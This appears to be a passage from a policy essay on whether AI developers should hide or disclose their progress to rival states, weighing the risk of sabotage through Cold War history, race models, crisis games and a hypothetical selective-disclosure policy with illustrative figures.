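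A calculating rival would respond to secrecy by trusting its analysts less. With the starting estimates used earlier for the attack rule, missile strikes are worthwhile only if the chance of a decisive advantage is above 46%. If secrecy reduced an alarm's reliability from 47% to 25%, the rival might therefore ignore it instead of attacking. The danger comes from leaders who cannot accept the risk of missing a real threat, and Arnold thinks the stakes would push them toward that attitude. Warning signs include a government beginning to act on single reports, or its leaders arguing in public that waiting for proof is too dangerous, as American officials did before the invasion of Iraq.

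Arnold gives four reasons why states will misjudge each other's progress:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to track, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. Arnold's example is the surprise of DeepSeek-R1.
- Progress may come in bursts, so that a breakthrough is complete before a rival has recognised it.
- At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites, and there are more in allied countries. Arnold thinks that Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although their open models reveal a good deal.
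- States would have to spy on each other, and spying can itself cause a crisis. The methods that show how far a project has come can also steal its results.

Even a developer that hid nothing would cause some of these problems, because its own staff cannot predict a burst of progress. Secrecy makes the most difference when a rival is trying to track algorithms and scattered sites. A rival may have lost track if its agencies' estimates grow further apart, or jump whenever a company releases a model.

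### The fear of being struck first

Arnold also describes a spiral in which both sides attack although neither wants to. Each side reasons that the other will strike if it thinks superintelligence is close, that whoever is struck first will lose, and that it must therefore strike first. Each also knows the other is reasoning the same way.

Suppose a state loses 30 if it strikes first. If it waits, it loses 50 if the other side strikes and nothing otherwise. Striking first is better only if the chance of being struck is above 30/50, or 60%. Below that level, each state prefers to wait, and knowing this makes both safer. Above it, each side's fear of being struck gives the other more reason to fear the same. Something therefore has to start the spiral, and under heavy secrecy a false alarm could be enough.

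With AI, the spiral may be harder to start than Arnold suggests. He assumes that the side struck first loses, but sabotage often only delays a project, and the victim can sabotage the attacker's project in return, as both teams did in the exercises that MIRI described. If being struck first meant a loss of only 35, striking first would make sense only if the chance of being struck exceeded 86%. Backup copies and spare data centres also slow the spiral, because they reduce the loss from being struck first.

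The clearest warning sign would be a government giving its cyber units or missile forces advance permission to attack AI projects. Such permission saves time, which matters only to a state that expects to be attacked soon.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold and other critics a month later. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would create these dangers even if nobody had proposed MAIM. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in June 2026, gives this some support. It models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other, although both would gain from cooperating. In the model, cooperation brings the highest economic growth,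 but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter. They say that laws constrain people with words as loose as "reasonable", and that a state can start with a loose threat and clarify it in later talks. They accept that some threats are too vague to be useful, such as a threat to attack when someone reaches "AGI". They expect that if talks fail, a mild act of sabotage would show the developer that it has gone too far. That would not work if the developer mistook the sabotage for an accident or blamed someone else.

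Like *Superintelligence Strategy*, their essay relies on the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections. Inspections would let states enforce earlier and more exact red lines and give them more time to react.

This is a fair defence of MAIM, but it is also an argument against opacity. If poor visibility leads to mistaken attacks in any race, a developer that reduces visibility makes them more likely. If a developer hardened its project and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of hostile intent. They warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation". They welcome ambiguity about how a rival would respond to a project, but they want the project itself to stay visible.

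### When the rival assumes the worst

A cautious government may plan for the most dangerous possibility it cannot rule out. Suppose the rival puts the chance that a project will bring a decisive advantage between 20% and 70%, with an average of 40%. With the other starting estimates unchanged, the rival would hold back if it acted on the average and attack if it acted on the top of the range. Secrecy that widened the range without changing the average could therefore provoke a rival that planned for the worst, but would not affect one that used the average.

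In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note that knowing too little about an opponent can lead a state to attack pre-emptively or become complacent, while knowing more can make it confident of victory. They think much depends on whether AI's benefits appear gradually, in which case a state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting, or abruptly, which gives it a stronger reason to attack. A developer that hides its progress makes it harder for a rival to confirm that improvement is still gradual.

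The closest thing to an experimental test is *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In early 2023, CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was under attack by another nuclear power. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group learned how capable the enemy's military AI was, while the other learned only that the enemy had such AI, which is close to partial uncertainty.

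The groups did not differ significantly on most measures, including their mix of diplomatic, economic and military tools, the overall pressure they applied, the targets they chose and the risk of nuclear war they saw. But the uninformed group probed more. In the first round, 60% of its choices were of medium strength, compared with 36% in the informed group. The informed group sent more than twice as many of the mildest signals. In the last round, after large conventional attacks, the uninformed group hit back significantly harder. Its players argued that a stronger blow would make up for what they did not know and end the crisis sooner.

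That result is weak evidence. CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups. If ignorance made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. The enemy's moves were also fixed in advance and always escalated, so the games cannot show whether ignorance starts wars, though they suggest it could make a war worse once it has begun.

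A rival that has started to assume the worst will probably show it in its planning. Its officials will quote only the top of each estimated range and treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

A rival that cannot see enough of a state's AI progress will usually try to find out more. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services need little reason to spy on foreign AI, and that military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt an opponent's technology. CNAS (2026), a report from another Washington think tank, recommends that the United States track China's progress towards AGI more closely and hold an exercise on when it might intervene. Each step would be a sensible precaution, but Chinese officials could read the two together as preparation for sabotage.

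The problem is worst in computer networks. A hacker who has broken in to read files can often use the same access to delete them or corrupt a training run, and the developer cannot tell which the hacker intends. Both groups of CSIS players sent more surveillance aircraft and other sensors, even though they worried that the enemy might mistake these for the start of an attack. Arnold adds that the United States and the Soviet Union came to tolerate some of each other's spying, but that failed missions still caused dangerous moments. It is unclear whether the United States and China would tolerate as much if they thought the future balance of power was at stake.

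More spying can also produce more false alarms. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. In London they counted the lit windows of government buildings at night. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, they sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe the reports themselves.

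A developer can get some idea of an intruder's purpose from what the intruder targets. In February 2024 American agencies concluded that a group of Chinese hackers called Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, partly because its targets, such as water utilities, had little value for espionage. By the same reasoning, hackers who copy research files are probably spying, while those who map a data centre's power and cooling controls may be planning to shut it down.

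### When deception comes to light

Lying about AI progress is riskier than refusing to reveal it. Arnold imagines China releasing false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is. He considers this rational for a state that fears sabotage, but destabilising, especially if the United States discovered the deception.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how secrecy can raise the risk of attack. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba while assuring Washington it would not do so. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, meant to announce them in November, once they were in place. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing them. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. Khrushchev soon agreed to remove the missiles, but the Americans no longer trusted his word, so Soviet crews had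 to uncover the missiles on the decks of departing ships for American aircraft to count.

Washington also did not know that the Soviet Union had already brought nuclear warheads for short-range weapons to Cuba. The warheads could have devastated an invasion force, but because they were secret, they gave Kennedy no reason to rule out an invasion.

Distrust can persist after the government that caused it is gone. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme and agreed to let American and British experts visit some of the sites. The visits broke down within a few years over access to military laboratories. In 2021 the US State Department still judged that Russia had an offensive programme. Iraq truthfully denied having weapons of mass destruction in 2003, but its denials had no credibility because of its earlier deceptions.

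An AI developer in this position that promised to end an intelligence recursion would find it hard to prove that it had stopped, because it could not show that it had deleted every copy of a model. By contrast, a state can ship missiles away in plain view. A rival that has caught the developer lying will probably ask for access to buildings, chips and staff rather than more statements.

### When secrecy misleads the developer's own leaders

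Secrecy can also keep the truth from the people who have to reassure the rival. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, passed on the false assurances about Cuba in good faith, because Moscow had not told him about the missiles. At the arms control talks that began in 1969, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, who were not supposed to know them.

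Leaders already find AI hard to understand, even without secrecy. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, and none was confident that they could predict how AI would change the field. The retired general Jack Shanahan described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues think governments need better information from AI companies, much as Cold War strategists relied on nuclear scientists. A closed project would leave fewer people able to provide that information.

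In a crisis this could be disastrous. A president who had heard only that the project was on schedule could not tell the rival whether a recursion had begun, and might promise limits that the project was already exceeding. The rival would then mistake the president's ignorance for deception. Outsiders might notice the problem when officials of the same government contradict one another about the project, or when its diplomats deny something that satellite images show.

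### Whether secrecy makes the race faster

Secrecy can speed up a race by making the secretive state look further ahead than it is. In early 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 long-range missiles ready by mid-1961. By September 1961, satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. By then, Kennedy had already asked Congress for money to build American missiles faster.

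In an earlier RAND model, the decision to speed up AI development depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks, including loss of control and war. Secrecy can distort both perceptions. A rival that cannot see the developer's lead may overestimate it, and one that never hears about the developer's accidents may underestimate the danger of going faster.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten the period of ambiguity. Secrecy is harmful, on her view, because it prolongs that period. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, since competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. By that reasoning, secrecy would help if it made rivals feel less pressure.

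The best-known argument that it might do so comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

*c* − *s*

wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking more risk. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a safe victory for its opponent is as bad as a disaster.

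Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own capabilities and one another's. With two teams, the winner's level of safety, which cannot exceed 1, is

- *μ*/(2*e*) if neither team knows any capability, including its own
- *c*/(1 + *e*) if each team knows only its own capability, where *c* is the winner's
- (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/*e* if both teams know both capabilities, where *c*₁ is the higher.

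The last formula shows why it can be dangerous for teams to know each other's progress. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can win by taking slightly more risk, so the leader has to cut safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the team behind. The average chance of disaster depends on *μ* and *e*.

| Range of capability and enmity | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
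| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Most of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability, which secrecy does not prevent. The last two columns show that when teams hide their capabilities from each other, the danger is unchanged in the first row, lower in the second and higher in the third. The model therefore supports secrecy less strongly than its general conclusion suggests.

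*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, assumes instead that a lead improves a team's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. The paper calls a race more decisive when a small lead makes a larger difference to that chance, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Teams compete harder and cut safety when they learn they are close to each other, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. Overall, more information increases the danger only when the race is highly decisive.

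A race to superintelligence between two states only months apart might be such a case, so this model leaves some room to argue that secrecy makes racing safer. But neither model includes sabotage, and the possibility of sabotage changes the value of information. News that the developer is far ahead may slow the race by leading the rival to give up, but it may also convince the rival that sabotage is its only remaining option.

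### What crisis exercises can show

Models rest on the assumption that states calculate, so researchers have also watched how people decide. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior advisers to the American president during an AI crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group must recommend what the president should do. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 runs, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play.

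RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots, which begins with reports from American intelligence. Participants who believed that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which agrees with the RAND finding on preventive attack that Clark quotes. Participants' advice also depended heavily on how much time they thought they had, which suggests that hiding how close a project is to completion could be risky.

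Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, run over four years. They repeatedly found that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended on international cooperation. These are the facilitators' observations, and some of the patterns may come from the game's rules.

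Exercises like these help planners find arguments and options they have overlooked. If organisers assign players to groups at random, as CSIS did, they can also test whether a piece of information changes players' choices. The exercises cannot measure how likely a real attack is, because players risk nothing and often come from only one of the countries involved. A direct test of opacity would give some groups good information about a project's progress and others good information about its weak points or the likely retaliation, and would let all of them wait and spy before deciding. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

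## Choosing what to hide and what to show

A developer can deliberately reveal some facts about a project and hide others. This is called selective disclosure, and armed forces do it routinely. The developer can decide separately whether to reveal the project's existence, scale, progress and weak points, and the response an attack would bring, because each affects a rival's decision differently.

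### When armed forces reveal a secret

Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them, but some may not. Green and Long (2017) call these clandestine capabilities in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A state that wants to deter an enemy with one has to reveal it, and may make it useless by doing so. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its advantage.

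Green and Long suggest that governments consider how unique a capability is and how easily an opponent could counter it. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. It had no substitute, and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the flaws it exploited, so secrecy was the obvious choice. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted their radio messages. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long (2019), reaches the same general conclusion, that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and the opponent may not be able to counter.

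A government can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, and adds that a completely secret weapon may disappoint in battle because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, but fed it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

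The same reasoning works for a data centre. A rival will probably find a large building anyway, so the developer loses little by showing it. If one transformer supplies the whole site, a rival could exploit that at once, so the developer should hide this weakness until it has installed a second transformer. The developer could partly reveal its ability to recover from an attack by inviting observers to watch it shut down a training run at one site and resume it at another, without telling them where it keeps the backup copies.

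### When inspection helps an attacker

Showing a site to a rival can be dangerous even if the developer has nothing to hide about its intentions. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many arms agreements. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring detects cheating. An agreement is possible only if the two states can find a level of openness at which

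*τ*min ≤ *τ* ≤ *τ*max

When openness is below *τ*min, cheating is worth the risk of being caught. Above *τ*max, the monitoring state learns so much about the other's weaknesses that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, some workable level of openness would always exist. This qualifies Debs and Monteiro's argument that hidden military investment leads to war, because a state could remove the suspicion by opening up if that were safe.

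Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three different settings. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military effort over two centuries. It is harder to show that the trade-off, rather than domestic politics, stopped any particular agreement, and earlier scholars put more weight on politics.

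Under the rule for when sabotage is worthwhile, an inspection could backfire. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 0.6 and the chance that missile strikes would stop the project at 0.5, with the other starting estimates unchanged. The expected gain is 30 and the expected cost is 32, so it does not attack. Inspectors then persuade the rival that the project is less dangerous, and it lowers its estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage to 0.4. But they also see how the site gets its power, so the rival raises its estimate of the chance that strikes would succeed to 0.9. The expected gain is now 36, which gives the rival reason to attack even though it fears the project less. If the inspectors had seen the chips but not the power supply, the expected gain would have fallen to 20.

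The severity of the trade-off depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be mild where civilian companies own the facilities and a free press already reports on them, as is the case for most American data centres. It gets worse if the same chips also do military or intelligence work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies their theory to AI and lists what a monitor might learn while checking the size of a training run: how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security and how a laboratory organises its work. Over time, routine reports could also reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments, and the rival could reanalyse them later with better AI.

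Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected state check what the monitor collected. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a capable state. Better analysis helps the monitoring state detect cheating, but it may make agreement harder because it also gives the inspected state more reason to restrict access.

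### Existence and scale

Hiding a project's existence removes the rival's reason to attack for as long as the secret holds. If the secret leaks, the rival may take the concealment itself as evidence of a bid for dominance. Hiding a project also undermines the developer's other assurances. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a promise about known AI systems can reassure the rival only if the rival is confident that no powerful systems are hidden from it.

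Showing the scale of a project lets the rival put an upper limit on the threat from computing power alone. It also reveals how much the rival would have to destroy, but satellites would probably reveal that anyway. The MAIM proposal calls for projects to stay visible, whereas Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the infrastructure. A developer could hide its backup copies and the layout of its sites without affecting a count of its chips, but if it hid some of the chips, the rival could no longer check the total.

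The developer also has to want the rival to know the truth. Daley thinks two states might exchange warnings about large training runs if neither expected a small lead to last. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to take part.

### Progress

Progress is the hardest of the five facts to decide about. Showing it calms a rival that has overestimated the developer but alarms one that has underestimated it. Drexler, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, argues that uncertainty about who would win pushes states towards cooperation. If one state became confident of winning, the other might see an existential threat and take extreme measures. If a developer followed this reasoning consistently, hiding large leads and showing small ones, its rival would learn that silence means a large lead. The developer would do better to decide in advance what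 to publish and keep to that whatever the results.

Even a warning about safety can reveal progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, so that defenders could fix them. Competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model capable of finding them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem. A laboratory finds proof that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. A competitor that hears the warning decides whether to speed up its own research. The warning is indirect evidence of the laboratory's progress, because advanced projects find such dangers more often.

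In Ding's main numerical example, 70% of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and the competitor speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced. Advanced laboratories have more to lose, so only 18% of them issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The competitor speeds up after 61% of public warnings. If laboratories can also warn defenders privately, it speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the warnings reduce the risk of an accident more than six times as much. The competitor cannot speed up more than 8% of the time, because advanced laboratories would then all warn privately and a public warning would no longer be a sign of progress.

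The percentages come from invented inputs and assume that the private channel never leaks and that the competitor can only speed up, not attack. Some evidence suggests that competitors do react to small clues. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A state considering sabotage would see the same clues and think it more likely that the developer is about to gain a decisive advantage.

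Private warnings therefore seem better than public ones for a developer that fears sabotage, and developers could include them in the confidential reports that state laws already require. Kokotajlo would object that this leaves the public unable to judge the danger. Keeping warnings private also works only if companies cooperate, because a rival may treat one company's boast as evidence of the American government's abilities. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

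### Weak points

Almost everyone who wants to protect AI projects from sabotage would hide the projects' weak points, because that makes an attack less likely to succeed. Supporters of MAIM disagree because they want projects to remain vulnerable. Barnett and Scher's window of security also depends on governments being able to interfere with one another's work.

There is a reasonable argument that a rival has less reason to attack this year if it is sure it could still stop the project next year. If the developer gradually hides its weak points, the rival may attack while it still can. The developer can reduce this danger by securing its sites early, when the AI is not yet worth a war, or by accepting limits that reassure the rival as its chance of a successful attack declines.

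### The response to an attack

A developer can tell a rival that it would respond to sabotage without saying exactly how. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the United States write a detailed internal policy, mostly classified, to guide officials in responding to theft, sabotage or coercion, and a short public policy that is deliberately less specific. They argue that a rival may now reasonably consider the risk of stealing or sabotaging AI acceptable, because private companies own most of the systems and the government has not said what it would do to protect them.

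This approach keeps most of the benefit of leaving the rival uncertain about retaliation, without letting it assume that nothing would happen. The developer also avoids the embarrassment of making a precise threat and not following through. But Gekker and colleagues warn that a public policy naming particular AI assets as strategic could reveal to a rival which ones are valuable and vulnerable. They also note that American agencies usually work out who carried out a major cyberattack but find it harder to prove this in public. The government therefore has to decide in advance, in its internal policy, whether it would retaliate on evidence it cannot publish.

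Too few people may know the internal policy. Green and Long describe American war games in which players learned nothing about secret capabilities and had to trust that they would work. One participant called the capabilities "magic pixie dust". Officials who have only practised this way may not know what they can threaten in a real crisis.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

A rival also wants to know what the developer would do with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They adapt a game from research on military threats:

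1. The developer knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. The developer sends a signal that carries a cost, *m*.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
3. If the rival does not attack, the developer gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive developer would gain *V* from using it, and a restrained one would gain nothing.

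What matters is when the developer pays *m*.

| Type of cost | When the developer pays | Example | Can it make restraint believable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation | Yes, if *m* is at least *V* |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI obey rules | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | No |
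| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if *m* is large enough |

With tied hands, an aggressive developer that breaks its promise gets *V* − *m*, which is no better than keeping the promise if *m* is at least *V*. With a sunk cost, it gets *V* − *m* for breaking the promise and −*m* for keeping it. Because it loses *m* either way, an aggressive developer would accept the cost, avoid an attack and then use its advantage anyway. In the basic game, tying hands works by making an aggressive developer behave like a restrained one, not by revealing which type it is.

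A large enough *m* is hard to find. A state that could dominate the world might no longer care about its reputation, and a sum that is large today might be trivial in an economy transformed by AI. Leaders also change, and those who stay may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike and limiting the most secret weapons programmes. They warn that a rival could take even these reforms as a sign that new AI weapons are on the way.

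One of their more speculative ideas is to place many AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack the host at the same time as its main target. The arrangement would also reveal where those chips are.

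Patell and Guest concede that credible restraint is very difficult if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They think real rivals will doubt both points, so a promise would not have to be fully believable. The attack rule supports this view. With the starting estimates, the expected gain from missile strikes is 42% of what the rival would lose if the developer won. If the rival saw a 25% chance that the developer would keep its promise and do it no harm, that expected loss would fall from 100 to 75. The expected gain from strikes would then fall from 42 to 31.5, just below their cost of 32. But the promise would do much less to deter a covert cyberattack with an expected cost of 3. Even if that attack had only a 20% chance of success, the rival would have to be at least 75% sure that the developer would keep its promise before holding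 back.

### Proving a limit without showing the work

Drexler proposes that states verify that one another's weapons stay within agreed limits, without learning how the weapons work. Drexler's phrase for this is "structured transparency enables constrained opacity". For an AI project, it would mean proving that no training run had exceeded an agreed size, without revealing the model, the data or the training method.

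Special hardware might make such proofs possible. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that each have a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The second processor records what the chip does and can confirm narrow claims, such as how much computation a training run used. A stronger version could block any computation that breaks an agreed rule. The technology does not yet exist in a form that rival states would trust, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it may take several years to develop.

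Each state would fear that the other had built a secret weakness into the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side design a processor and that the device lock itself if the two processors disagree. Independent testers would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, a state that had tampered with 1,000 devices would face a 63% chance that at least one of them was in the sample.

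Even if the hardware worked perfectly, a state could run a secret project on chips without the extra processor, so governments would have to track chip production and keep looking for undeclared sites. A limit on computation also becomes weaker as training methods improve. Some versions of the hardware would also give a rival a new way to sabotage the project. Aarne and Petrie discuss a system in which two groups of states could each switch off much of the other's AI computing power, which they compare to a less explosive form of MAIM. A developer that wants protection from sabotage should accept hardware that reports on its chips, but be much more careful about hardware that can turn them off.

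### Resilience instead of secrecy

Some proposals for preventing an AI war, such as Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", rely much less on what the rival knows. Under his proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather the best intelligence it could, avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure hard to disable. Mazarr believes superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single advance would justify a desperate attack. If he is wrong and an intelligence recursion takes only months, promises and gradual adaptation may come too late.

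Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI and to hide parts of its own. These aims are in tension, because if China did the same, both countries would spend more on spying and learn less. Resilience avoids this problem, because it works even if the rival knows about it.

Frelinger and Mueller go further. Their AGI Rideout strategy aims to ensure that the United States avoids disaster and still has choices however the race goes, not to win the race or slow it down. A government that adopted this strategy would have less to fear from a rival's success, and so less reason to sabotage the rival. The same would be true of a rival that adopted it, which gives the United States a reason to publish its ideas about resilience. But resilience is expensive, and neither proposal shows that it could protect a state from an opponent with a decisive advantage.

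The public posture that Gekker and colleagues recommend is compatible with both strategies. It would make retaliation seem more likely, whereas resilience makes an attack less likely to succeed. Mazarr's promise not to attack first would instead address the fear that the developer is preparing its own sabotage.

### A policy for a hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer has one large complex with 400,000 H100-equivalents and thinks it is about six months ahead. It wants to prevent sabotage without revealing its methods, so it adopts the following policy.

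| Fact | What it shows | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | The address of every site with frontier AI chips | Nothing |
| Scale | The number of chips, and a limit on the size of training runs that it will not exceed without 60 days' notice | The purpose of each run |
| Progress | A fixed set of facts, published on fixed dates | Training methods, unreleased models and detailed test results |
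| Weak points | That it can recover from the loss of a site | The layout of power, cooling and networks, and the location of backups |
| Response | That it will treat sabotage as a hostile act | The particular response to each kind of attack |

It reports dangerous findings privately to governments and to evaluators like those now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Until suitable hardware exists, inspectors count the chips and read a power meter that can detect training, but they do not see the control rooms.

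Before the policy, missile strikes are worthwhile at the rival's starting estimates. Suppose the policy lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage (*p*) from 0.6 to 0.45, because the rival partly believes the limit. Hidden weak points and real spare capacity cut the chance of a successful attack (*s*) from 0.7 to 0.5, and the public posture raises the chance of retaliation (*r*) from 0.5 to 0.6. The table shows how the policy would do if parts of it failed.

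| Situation | *p* | *s* | *r* | Gain | Cost | Does attack pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy works | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.5 | 38 | No |
| Spies find most of the weak points | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36 | 38 | No |
| Better methods weaken the limit, and spies find some weak points | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 39 | 38 | Yes |
| The rival discovers an undeclared site | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 45 | 38 | Yes |
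| The rival stops believing in retaliation | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 22.5 | 20 | Yes |
| The developer hides the sites and limits too, and the rival assumes the worst | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 | 38 | Yes |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate which failures matter most. The policy can still work after a serious leak about weak points, because the rival is less afraid of the project than it was. It fails if the rival discovers an undeclared site, which would make every earlier statement look like a lie. A developer that adopts this policy therefore has to give up all secret sites, including any it wanted as insurance. In return, it lowers the risk of an attack. In the last row, a developer with the same weak points hidden and the same threat of retaliation could still provoke one by showing nothing.

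The policy does little to stop hackers. A covert cyberattack with an expected loss of 3 for the rival is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 7%, compared with 5% without the policy. Hiding a site's layout would also not protect it from a weapon that affects a whole region. Drexler mentions a nuclear explosion high above the coast, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics for hundreds of kilometres without directly harming people. The developer would need shielded equipment or sites in distant parts of the country to withstand such an attack.

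The limit on training runs leaves a large gap, because AI can also improve by reasoning for longer, and AI researchers could make much progress without a large training run. The developer could also offer to limit the computing power these researchers use, but their work looks much like ordinary customer use.

The most dangerous moment would come if the developer decided to exceed the limit. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that wants to break an agreement openly shuts out the inspectors first, so that the other side cannot use their access in an attack. A rival that received 60 days' notice and then saw the inspectors leave would conclude that it had two months to act. A longer notice period would give diplomats more time to negotiate a new limit, but also give the rival more time to prepare an attack.
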